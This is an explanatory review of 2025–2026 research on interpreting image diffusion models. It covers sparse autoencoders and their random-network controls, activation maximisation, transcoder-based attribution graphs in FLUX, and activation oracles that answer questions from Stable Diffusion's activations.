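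The researchers inspected the features and found that ITDA's entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not reflect this difference, because a scorer can pick out the pictures that fit "blue area" as easily as those that fit "hat".

Steering worked only when the prompt was already close to the feature. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that later layers can make little use of a feature unless earlier layers have produced something related to it. If so, a label such as "anime style" is incomplete, because it leaves out the conditions under which the feature has an effect.

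### One dictionary for many steps

A concept's activation pattern changes as the noise is removed. A single dictionary for all the steps may therefore need several entries for one concept, or learn an average direction that doesn't fit any step well. Training a separate dictionary for each step, as Tinaz's group did, avoids this but makes it hard to follow a feature across steps. Entries with the same number in different dictionaries don't generally represent the same feature, so researchers have to match them afterwards.

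Several projects have nevertheless used one dictionary for all steps. Surkov's group found that the features they learned from a one-step model also worked, without further training, in ordinary SDXL, which takes many steps. SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja (2025), trains a single autoencoder on all the steps and suppresses a concept's features to make the generator "unlearn" it. Unlearning doesn't require perfect feature labels, but the dictionary must capture the whole concept. If part of the concept lies in the reconstruction error, or in features that nobody selected, the generator may still be able to draw it.

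TIDE (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also shares one dictionary across the steps, but its encoder receives the step number as well, so it can detect the same feature from different patterns at different steps. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) shares a dictionary across all 50 steps and four blocks of SDXL, with small adapters to allow for the differences. Lei and Yao report that the representation of a concept shifts from the earliest of these blocks towards the later ones as denoising proceeds.

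Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, treat the whole sequence of activations at one position as a single input. The difficulty is that most of each activation carries over from the one before. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they recorded six of the 50 steps, and a linear prediction from each recorded step to the next already explained about 67% of the variation. An autoencoder trained on the raw sequence would use many of its features to describe this repetition. They therefore subtract the prediction first:

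rᵢ = hᵢ − (Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the activation at the ith recorded step, and Wᵢ and cᵢ are the fitted parameters of the prediction. Suppose one value is 4.0 and the prediction for the next step is 0.9 times that, or 3.6. If the next value is actually 5.6, the residual is 2.0. The autoencoder receives the first activation and the five sets of residuals, so its features mostly describe what is new at each step.

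With this method, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their effect at one transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences. To check the timing, the researchers switched the prompt (for example, from a cat to a tiger) at one of four known points, then used the five features that changed most to estimate when the switch happened. The estimate was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25%, the chance level, for the autoencoder trained on raw sequences.

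The method explained less of the variation in the original activations than the raw version did (47% against 58%). When a classifier could read all their features, separate dictionaries for each step were also better at timing (63% against 45%), though they can't follow one feature through the process.

On a diffusion transformer, Yeung and colleagues compared their method with their own version of TIDE. A classifier using five features located a switch correctly in 62% of cases with their method and 54% with the TIDE version, against 33% by chance. When they removed the information in the size of the change, the two methods did equally well. They also note that knowing when a feature changes doesn't show what the feature means or whether it causes anything.

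### Does the autoencoder find the features or make them?

An autoencoder returns a dictionary whatever activations it receives, so the existence of a dictionary isn't evidence that the generator works with those features. One reason for doubt is how much the dictionaries leave out. The standard measure is the explained variance,

1 − E‖h − h′‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. With 20 active features, Tinaz's autoencoders explained between 44.8% and 65.3% of the variance when the generator used the prompt. The rest could be unimportant, or it could include something the generator needs. Tinaz and colleagues avoid part of the problem by adding directions to the original activation instead of replacing it with the imperfect copy.

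An autoencoder that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily learn more useful features. Stable Diffusion runs its network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. Tinaz and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed some of the activations from the run without the prompt more accurately, explaining up to 77.7% of the variance, but their features were worse at predicting the layout. Some features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture contained. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features to fill its quota. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step diffusion transformers and likewise found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while most of its dictionary is unused.

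Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations with known directions to test whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also find the true directions. They made 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them for each example. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. This is somewhat reassuring for the studies by Surkov, Tinaz and Shabalin, which used TopK, although it still missed more than half of the directions.

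The dictionary also depends on the researcher's choices. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which the features changed with the settings and the random starting weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that features become more specific as the dictionary grows, because each one has less to explain. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs where a large one has a feature for each breed. Both could be useful, but neither would be a definitive list of what the generator represents.

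### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues' main experiment is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on labels. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made a second version of each, replacing the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained autoencoders on both versions, and a language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Features scored near chance when each word was given a new random input every time it appeared, so the method does not give everything a high score.

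The likely reason, as with the untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's tests, is that random layers pass on some of their input. An autoencoder can find the pattern a particular word produces, and a language model can label it correctly, but the label is not evidence of what the network learned.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed the encoder at random values in one version, fixed the decoder's directions at random values in another, and kept those directions close to their random starting points in a third. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary ones.

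The comparison with the third version is less damaging than it sounds, because that version's "random" features could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allowed them to turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any meaningful one, so their cosine similarity is about zero. Turning the random direction by 37 degrees can raise that to 0.6.

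As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published Heap's control for an image generator. Shabalin and colleagues cite Heap's result and warn that their own labels may reflect simple image properties, such as colour. The nearest evidence comes from Chen's group, whose probes located objects far less accurately in a randomised Stable Diffusion than in the trained one. This suggests features for whole objects need training, but a random network might still produce convincing features for colours and textures.

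A control using a generator with random weights would need a slightly different design, because the generator would produce only noise and a labelling model would have nothing to describe. Researchers could instead add noise to the latents of real photographs, run these through both the trained and the random network, and label the features from the photographs. The random network would probably do best near the end of denoising, when the latent contains little noise and the picture's colours are already in the input.

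### What the defenders can say

Heap's results also partly support the use of sparse autoencoders. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few, and they didn't become more complex in deeper layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular words. The labels' scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues also note that an earlier study of a one-layer language model and another of a chess model did distinguish trained networks from random ones. They recommend keeping autoencoders and adding random networks as controls, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

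There is also some evidence of abstract features in vision, though it comes from an image encoder, not a generator. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features of the encoder DINOv2 that respond to every class in a broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to nothing else. Across all layers, 479 autoencoder features covered more than 99% of a category, compared with six of the same number of random directions and none of the encoder's original units. This supports the claim that autoencoders can find such categories, but only about one in a thousand of all the features were of this kind. The random directions were in a trained network, so this isn't the control that Heap's group used.

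The best evidence that the features found in image generators are meaningful is that researchers can use them to change the picture. Tinaz's group could put an object in a chosen quarter of the image 80% of the time, which an overly generous labelling model can't explain. Xu and colleagues report similar success with features selected by a text query such as "red dress". Their program compares the query with the image patches that most activate each feature, then adds the best-matching feature inside the dress. A single feature gave up to 86% of the improvement achieved by a method that used activations from a finished target picture. However, they tried several strengths for each case and kept the best, so a user with one attempt should expect less improvement.

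Critics reply that simpler tools often work as well. Korznikov and colleagues point to studies of language models in which autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) argue that unsupervised features are often entangled or noisy, so in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* they fix the list of concepts before training. They tested this on the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and changed a character's hair colour correctly in all of the more than 50 pictures they checked. Fixing the list gives up the chance of discovering unlisted concepts, which was the original attraction of autoencoders.

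A successful edit also doesn't show that the generator has a single direction for a concept. Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, used an autoencoder on FLUX's text encoder and found directions that add a smile or a laugh. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares those directions with ones found without an autoencoder. For "smile" and "anime", both methods can make the edit, but the cosine similarity between their directions was close to zero. The two directions may share a small component that produces most of the edit, or the generator may respond to several quite different directions in the same way. Both methods change the prompt's representation, not the denoising network's activations, so the same comparison still needs to be made for directions in those activations.

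## Finding what drives a feature of a diffusion model, 2026

Adding a feature to a generator's activations shows how the feature changes the picture, but not what activates it. The pictures that activate it most are a clue, though they may have several things in common. In 2026, two research groups developed methods for finding what activates a feature in a diffusion model. One group searches for a picture that activates the feature as strongly as possible. The other traces the feature's activation back to earlier features and to the words of the prompt.

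### DeepDream for a diffusion model

In May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski introduced *latent visualization by optimization*, which adapts activation maximisation, the method behind DeepDream, from classifiers to generators. They apply it to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. The features come from a sparse autoencoder that Cywiński and Deja had trained for SAeUron on one layer in the second half of the U-Net.

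Because a denoising network takes a noisy latent and a timestep, the search needs some extra steps:

1. Choose the noise level. Stable Diffusion has 1,000 timesteps, and a feature may respond to different things at different ones. The researchers run the generator on its training pictures and count how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each timestep. They keep up to three peaks, at least 100 timesteps apart, and run a separate search for each.
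2. Make a starting picture by steering the generator with the same feature, and encode it as a latent z.
3. Mix z with fresh random noise, in the proportion that belongs to the chosen timestep.
4. Run the network as far as the chosen layer, read off the feature's activation, and change z slightly to increase it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a hundred times, which takes about a minute.
5. Decode z into a picture.

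Step 3 uses the same mixture as training, z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε. Without it, the network would receive a clean latent with a timestep that normally comes with a noisy one. If α_t is 0.8 and σ_t is 0.6, a latent value of 1.5 with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the noise value is 1 at the next update, the same latent value becomes 1.8. A pattern has to excite the feature despite these changes. The added noise improved some pictures and spoiled others, so the researchers ran each search with and without noise and reported the better result.

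The search changes the latent instead of the pixels because working back through the autoencoder as well would be about ten times slower and would add more of the checkerboard noise that troubled earlier methods. But it creates a new problem. Most values in an ordinary latent lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder turns values outside that range into glaring, overexposed colours. Two penalties discourage this:

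R_range = mean(max(0, |z| − 3)²)

R_moment = |mean(z)| + |sd(z) − 1|

The first penalty adds nothing for a value of 2.5 and adds 4 to the sum, before averaging, for a value of 5. The second penalty keeps the latent's average near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. The researchers also used techniques from work on classifiers, such as small random shifts and rotations, and they weakened the high-frequency components of the gradient.

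### Diagonals, people and parts of animals

For one feature, the search produced delicate coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right at all three peaks. The training pictures that activated this feature shared no object or texture, but their compositions followed the same diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that a person looking only at those pictures could easily miss the diagonal because their contents vary so much. For a second feature, two of the three peaks produced a human figure, and the matching training pictures contained people in various styles. The third peak produced a plain picture much like the starting one.

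For comparison, the researchers optimised single units of the same layer. One unit gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Another gave butterfly shapes at one peak and noise at the other two. They conclude that the autoencoder's features are easier to interpret than the units, which seems right for these examples. But "parts of animals" may be a fair description of the first unit, since all the training pictures that activated it showed animals.

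The activation levels don't separate the successes from the failures. The search raised the diagonal feature to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. It raised the two units to 14.3 and 11.7, compared with normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5. The researchers treat the feature's high activation as support for their interpretation, but they call the units' high activations *adversarial maxima*, which strongly activate a unit without looking like anything to a person. All three are roughly three to four times the normal level, so the only grounds for treating them differently are how the pictures look and how well they match the training pictures.

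An activation that far above normal also raises the problem that Geirhos's group found in a classifier. Diagonal strokes may activate the feature by a different route than ordinary diagonal compositions do. A layer-by-layer comparison could help settle this, but the researchers didn't report one.

### How much comes from the starting picture?

When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started the search from random noise, it failed on all six features and all six units they tested, producing only dense, fine-grained noise. The search therefore depends on its starting picture, which is made by steering the same feature the search is meant to explain. If steering a feature produces a rose and the search then sharpens the rose, the final picture mostly shows what the feature does to the generator's output, which may differ from what activates the feature.

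This objection is fairly weak for the two main examples. Steering the diagonal feature produced grey-beige pictures with no consistent diagonal, and steering the human-figure feature produced mostly plain grey-blue ones, so the diagonals and the figures must have appeared largely during the search. Other cases are less clear. For one feature, strong steering alone produced flowers, and the optimised images showed faded flowers. The random seed can also affect the images, as when a house-like shape appeared for several unrelated units that shared a seed.

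The researchers compared their starting pictures only with random noise. A good control would start the search for the diagonal feature from a picture made by steering a different feature. If the diagonals still appeared, it would be very unlikely that they came from the starting picture.

The picture also depends on the search settings. One feature's picture looked like a muddy crowd under weak constraints, but stronger random shifts and rotations turned it into cables, which also appeared in the feature's training pictures. The researchers suggest that the stronger constraints helped the search escape from a meaningless solution. They may be right, but they chose the settings by looking at the results, partly by how well these matched the training pictures, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the settings first. The noise also returned when the search ran for 1,000 or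 2,000 updates, so a clear picture depends on stopping early.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge that they judged everything by eye, and say that the field has no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is. They also note that they studied one layer of one generator and tuned the method on the first 30 units and the first 30 features. They add that a single feature may still respond to several things, and that the pictures can be no better than the autoencoder's dictionary. They write that many features gave clear pictures, but don't say what proportion did.

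Researchers could run a test like Borowski's even without an accepted measure. If people who studied the optimised diagonals predicted the feature's response to new pictures better than people who studied the training pictures, that would support the claim that the search reveals something the training pictures don't.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

An optimised image doesn't show how the network gets from the latent to the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the most productive next step is to find out which earlier features excite a later one. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov did this in *DifFRACT* (June 2026) for FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer that makes a picture in four denoising steps.

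A transformer block consists mainly of an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The MLP makes tracing difficult because an autoencoder's feature is usually spread over many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. An earlier feature may strengthen a later one in one picture and have no effect in another, depending on what else reaches those neurons.

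A *transcoder* avoids this by standing in for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method on language models. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP, z is the list of feature activations, and TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output. Training minimises

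‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where the second term keeps most features inactive. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict what comes out of the layer from what goes in. Its features therefore describe the layer's computation as well as its contents. They seem to be about as easy to understand. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each kind from a language model, without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

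FLUX begins with 19 blocks that keep the picture and the prompt in separate streams. Each stream has its own MLP, and the two exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. Each transcoder also receives the timestep. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream made about twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

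When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, the generator drew pictures with roughly the same composition and objects but different textures and small details. The final latents of the original and modified generators had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. The transcoders are therefore a good but imperfect copy of the MLPs, and the method has to keep track of what they miss.

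### Splitting a feature's input into a sum

The rest of the method comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who used transcoders to study language models. For one prompt and one denoising step, the researchers run the generator once and record its internal numbers. They then make three changes:

- They fix the attention weights at their recorded values, so that each position receives a weighted sum with known weights.
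- They fix the numbers by which the network divides its activations to keep them at a standard scale.
- They replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the recorded error, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong on this input.

For the recorded input, the altered network gives the same output as the generator, apart from rounding. But the path from any active feature to a later one now consists only of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. The input to the later feature, the *target*, therefore splits exactly into a sum:

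h = b + Σ Aₛ, with Aₛ = aₛ wₛ

Here h is the target's value before ReLU, b is a constant, aₛ is the activation of a source feature s, and wₛ is the weight that connects s to the target. The sources also include the transcoders' errors and the original inputs, which are the prompt's word vectors and the noisy latent. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of sum to a model that answers questions about pictures.

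In a made-up example, the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the target is a feature of the image stream that is active on red regions. This feature has three sources.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature active on "stop sign" | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Text feature active on "white" | 3.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Transcoder errors | – | – | 0.8 |

The contributions add up to 3.2. With a constant of −0.5, h is 2.7, so the red feature is active and the sign will probably be red. Doubling the activation for "white" would lower h only to 1.5. Switching off the "stop sign" feature would lower h to −0.9, which ReLU turns into zero. Researchers can therefore use the sum to choose an intervention to try, and to measure the part that nobody can interpret, the 0.8 from the errors.

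Repeating the calculation for each important source, then for the sources of those sources, gives an *attribution graph*. Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 rounds per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. They then combine the entries for the same feature at different positions and remove the least influential ones. A typical graph for an image feature still has about 310 nodes and 16,000 connections. The researchers built about 150 graphs, inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, and looked for patterns they could test. In the tests, annotators compared each altered picture with the original without knowing which intervention had produced the change.

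### From the prompt to the picture

The graphs measure how much a feature depends on the prompt at each denoising step. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at all four steps of FLUX.1 Schnell and added up the sizes of each stream's contributions. They repeated this on two generators that take more steps, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at matching noise levels. The table gives the text stream's average share.

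| Noise level | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The prompt's share is expected to be high at the start, because the image stream then contains only noise. How quickly it falls is more informative. In both versions of FLUX, most of the drop happens before the second of the four noise levels, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 depends on the prompt for much longer.

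An intervention supports this account. The researchers suppressed the text features for "cat" in FLUX.1 Schnell on 12 prompts for a picture with a cat, using three random seeds for each. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. Chen's group and Tinaz's group found the same pattern with probes and autoencoders on an older generator, so several methods now support the finding that objects depend on early steps. In a single example, suppressing the features for "watercolor" also worked only in the early steps. This is closer to Sammani's result, that a prompt has to set the style early, than to Tinaz's, that style is easiest to change in the middle steps.

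To suppress a feature, the researchers multiplied its activation by −30, and by up to −80 in other tests, rather than by 0, which would only switch it off. Such values never occur in ordinary use, so the pictures show how the generator responds to a strong push in the opposite direction. As a control in another experiment, the researchers used the −30 multiplier on two features that a graph ranked as unimportant, and all 85 pictures stayed the same. Large multipliers therefore don't disturb every picture, although multiplying a barely active feature by −30 would change little anyway.

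### Features that labels don't tell apart

In FLUX.1 Schnell, one feature in layer 12 is active on reflections in water and mirrors. Its graph has one dominant source, a feature in layer 11 that is active in almost the same places. A labelling model would probably call both "reflection", but suppressing them has different effects. Suppressing the layer-12 feature weakened the reflection in 48 pictures, and the water's surface stayed intact in 18 of them. Suppressing the layer-11 feature weakened the reflection in 44 pictures, and the surface stayed intact in 38. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the earlier feature is closer to where the idea of a reflection enters the computation, and that the later one also involves the surrounding surface.

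Another graph, for a text feature active on "baseball bat", included features active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the features for the bat itself replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of pictures. Suppressing the related features did so in only 6.3%, but in 87.5% it left an object of the same shape that annotators no longer recognised as a baseball bat. Ranking features by their activation on the words "baseball bat" would have missed the related features, which aren't active on those words.

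The 87.5% figure depends on who judges the pictures. The researchers also had a vision-language model, Qwen3.6, judge all of them. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other in four of the five experiments that had three annotators, but not in the bat experiment. There, Qwen identified a clear bat in 53 of the 114 stick-like objects that people had rejected, so by its count the related features made the object unrecognisable as a bat in only 37.5% of pictures. That is still more often than suppressing the bat features did.

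Graphs also contain negative connections. One text feature, active on the word "dog", lowers the activation of cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone turned the dog into a cat in 2.8% of pictures, and reversing the text feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the combined test used different strengths from the other two, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the text feature.

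Sometimes a feature with a convincing label has almost no effect. Given the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX often draws a cat anyway. The text stream contains features that respond to "without" and "empty", which suggests that it represents the request correctly. Amplifying these features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. Someone who read only the labels of the "empty" features might have concluded that FLUX uses them to leave things out.

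### Making a stop sign white

The most careful test compares features chosen from a graph with features chosen in simpler ways. FLUX tends to draw certain objects in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, so a request for a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate produces a red one. In the graph for the red feature, Mazur and colleagues found text features that associate the object with red, as in the made-up example. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in a minority of pictures. Suppressing it together with three of those text features worked for at least 26 of 30 random seeds on each of three prompts.

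Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one just because more features are suppressed, so the researchers compared only sets of four. All the sets contained the red feature and differed only in the other three. The researchers used eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and one annotator judged the images.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
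| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active alongside the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over the next best method, co-activation, is 5.4 points, which is not statistically significant. Co-activation only requires counting which features tend to be active together, so on this generator the graph adds little to the chance of getting the right colour. The graph does less damage to the object, but this advantage is uncertain because the gap of 7.9 points shrank to 2.5 and was no longer significant when Qwen judged the same pictures.

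With only eight prompts, one can dominate the result. The graph's features destroyed the object in 33 of the 240 pictures (13.8%), including all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry and only three from the other seven prompts. The researchers suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing the association removes the strawberry too. The graph's set also had an advantage, because it had already worked on three of the eight prompts.

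The results on other generators are more favourable to the graphs. The researchers trained new transcoders, traced new graphs and chose new features for each generator, with Qwen as the only judge. They counted only the cases in which the unaltered generator had drawn the object in red. On FLUX.1 Dev, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9% of these cases, against 62.7% for co-activation, and destroyed the object in 7.2%, against 31.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they gave the requested colour in 65.7% of cases, against 41.4%, but destroyed the object in a third, against 57.6%. The graph did better on both measures in both generators, so it probably does help to choose features, but with only five or six prompts per generator, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

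### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph explains the activation of one feature at one layer, position and denoising step. A picture depends on a great many such activations. In FLUX, it also depends on 41 later blocks that the graphs don't cover, three with separate streams and 38 that process the streams together. When an intervention turns a stop sign white, its effect has passed through all of these blocks, and the graph doesn't show how they processed it.

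Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also leaves out why the model attends where it does. It can show that information about "blue" reached the region where the cup is, but not why that region gave more weight to "blue" than to "red", which is what someone would want to know about a generator that mixes up the colours of an apple and a cup. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in language models where this gap made the graph essentially useless. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without showing how the model identified B as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns in language models by the features that interact to produce them. Mazur and colleagues leave the equivalent for image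 generators to future work.

Much of the sum also remains unexplained, especially for targets in the image stream. Named features account for 46% of the total there on average, and error terms for 30%. The error terms combine what the transcoders got wrong with the contributions of features that the search did not reach in time. The original inputs account for another 12%, and the rest is lost when the program discards small contributions. For targets in the text stream, features account for 84%.

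The exact sum describes the altered network. The real generator may behave differently when a feature is changed, because its attention weights can change too. To measure this, the researchers chose 30 influential features from each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time in the original FLUX.1 Schnell, and recorded how much each removal changed the other 29. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of these changes averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. Ameisen and colleagues obtained 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. A graph is therefore a useful guide to which features matter most, but it will often put two features of similar influence in the wrong order. The test compared only the sizes of the changes, so it doesn't check whether a connection that the graph marks as negative lowers the target.

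## Language models answer questions about a generator's activations, 2026

An attribution graph for one image feature has hundreds of nodes, and someone has to study them to learn anything about the picture. It would be much easier to ask a second model "What colour will the door be?" and have it answer from the generator's activations. A language model trained to answer questions from another model's activations is called an *activation oracle*. The first ones answered questions about other language models. In November 2026, Yamamoto and colleagues built one for an image generator.

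### Putting activations into a second model

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in *LatentQA*. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. To make one, they give the subject model a prompt that sets up some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and record its activations. Another language model writes the prompt and the questions. They then train a decoder model to produce the right answer from the activation and the question.

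Unlike a probe, the decoder accepts any question, but it can't necessarily answer every one. Barez and colleagues list generalising beyond the training examples as one of the method's difficulties.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Some ask about the subject model's instructions and some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest ask for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The oracle is a copy of the subject model with a small trained adapter. Its prompt contains a row of placeholders, and near the start of the network a program adds one recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each of them:

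h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so that the oracle never receives a vector far larger than usual. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the program shrinks a v of (0, 20) to (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9).

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on language models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it, so the oracle couldn't copy the word from the text. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On facts about invented people that the subject model had learned in training, the oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time.

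The oracles can recover information that never appears in the text, but most of their answers on these tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, and that it does not explain the mechanism behind what it reports.

### An oracle for Stable Diffusion

Yamamoto and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the subject model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as the reader. They call the resulting system the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle.

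They couldn't insert the generator's activations directly, because each has 1,536 numbers and Llama's have 4,096. Each block also has 1,024 of them, one per patch of the latent. Using only a few would leave out parts of the picture, and using them all would be slow. A small convolutional network therefore takes them as a 32-by-32 grid, shrinks it to 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8, and converts each of the remaining 64 vectors to Llama's size. These vectors replace 64 placeholders in the oracle's prompt.

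For training data, the researchers generated one picture from each of 500,000 prompts and recorded activations at three blocks and three denoising steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, wrote roughly five questions and answers per picture, or 2.5 million in all. Two of the five were about things in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing, and the other three were about things the prompt left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question might be what colour the letter is, with the answer "dark green".

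The answers to many such questions are easy to guess. The researchers therefore gave Luna each picture-specific question without the prompt or the picture, and discarded those it answered correctly with enough confidence. This removed almost 89,000 pairs.

Yamamoto and colleagues trained one oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step process. Training took about nine days per oracle on a single processor. For the first 1,000 updates they trained only the compressing network, because its output is meaningless at the start and Llama might otherwise have learned to ignore it. Each oracle was less accurate on activations from steps far from its own, so following a whole generation would take several oracles.

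### What the activations reveal at step 6

The researchers tested the oracles on pictures from 1,000 new prompts, asking 3,000 questions of each kind. The language model Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers, and the table shows the accuracy at step 6.

| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
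| Vision-language model shown the half-finished picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The test without activations measures how well the oracle can guess from the question alone. For details left open, it guesses correctly more than a third of the time even after the filtering, so the 66.6% shouldn't be read as the share of answers that came from the activations. Shuffling gives the oracle activations from a different question, to check whether any activations would help as much, for instance by providing information about what Stable Diffusion's pictures are usually like. The oracle scores 29 points higher with the right picture's activations than with shuffled ones, so it must be using information about that picture or its prompt.

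The vision-language model tests whether the same information is already visible. It has 11 billion parameters and sees the generator's current estimate of the finished picture, which comes from removing all the predicted noise at once:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t

At step 6 the decoded estimate is still blurred. The oracle did better than an ordinary vision-language model, but it had trained on 2.5 million questions of this type, while the vision-language model had no special practice on blurred previews. A fairer control would train the same vision-language model on the previews. Until someone does that, we don't know whether a trained model would find the details this one missed.

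The prompt is a harder complication because it also affects the activations. An ordinary language model that saw only the prompt correctly answered 80–90% of the questions about details in the prompt, far more than the oracle did, so the oracle isn't needed for those questions. On details the prompt didn't specify, the oracle beat the language model at every step. It also beat a vision-language model that received both the prompt and the preview.

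The oracle could still get details right without reading them directly from the activations. Suppose Stable Diffusion nearly always draws a dark green letter when the prompt is "capital letter a". The oracle could have learned this pattern over 500,000 pictures, and would then only need to recover the prompt from the activations to get the colour right. A language model that had never been trained on data from Stable Diffusion couldn't do the same. The study generated only one picture per prompt, so its results can't distinguish this from reading the colour itself. Generating ten pictures from one prompt with different noise, and asking the oracle about the details that vary, would settle the question.

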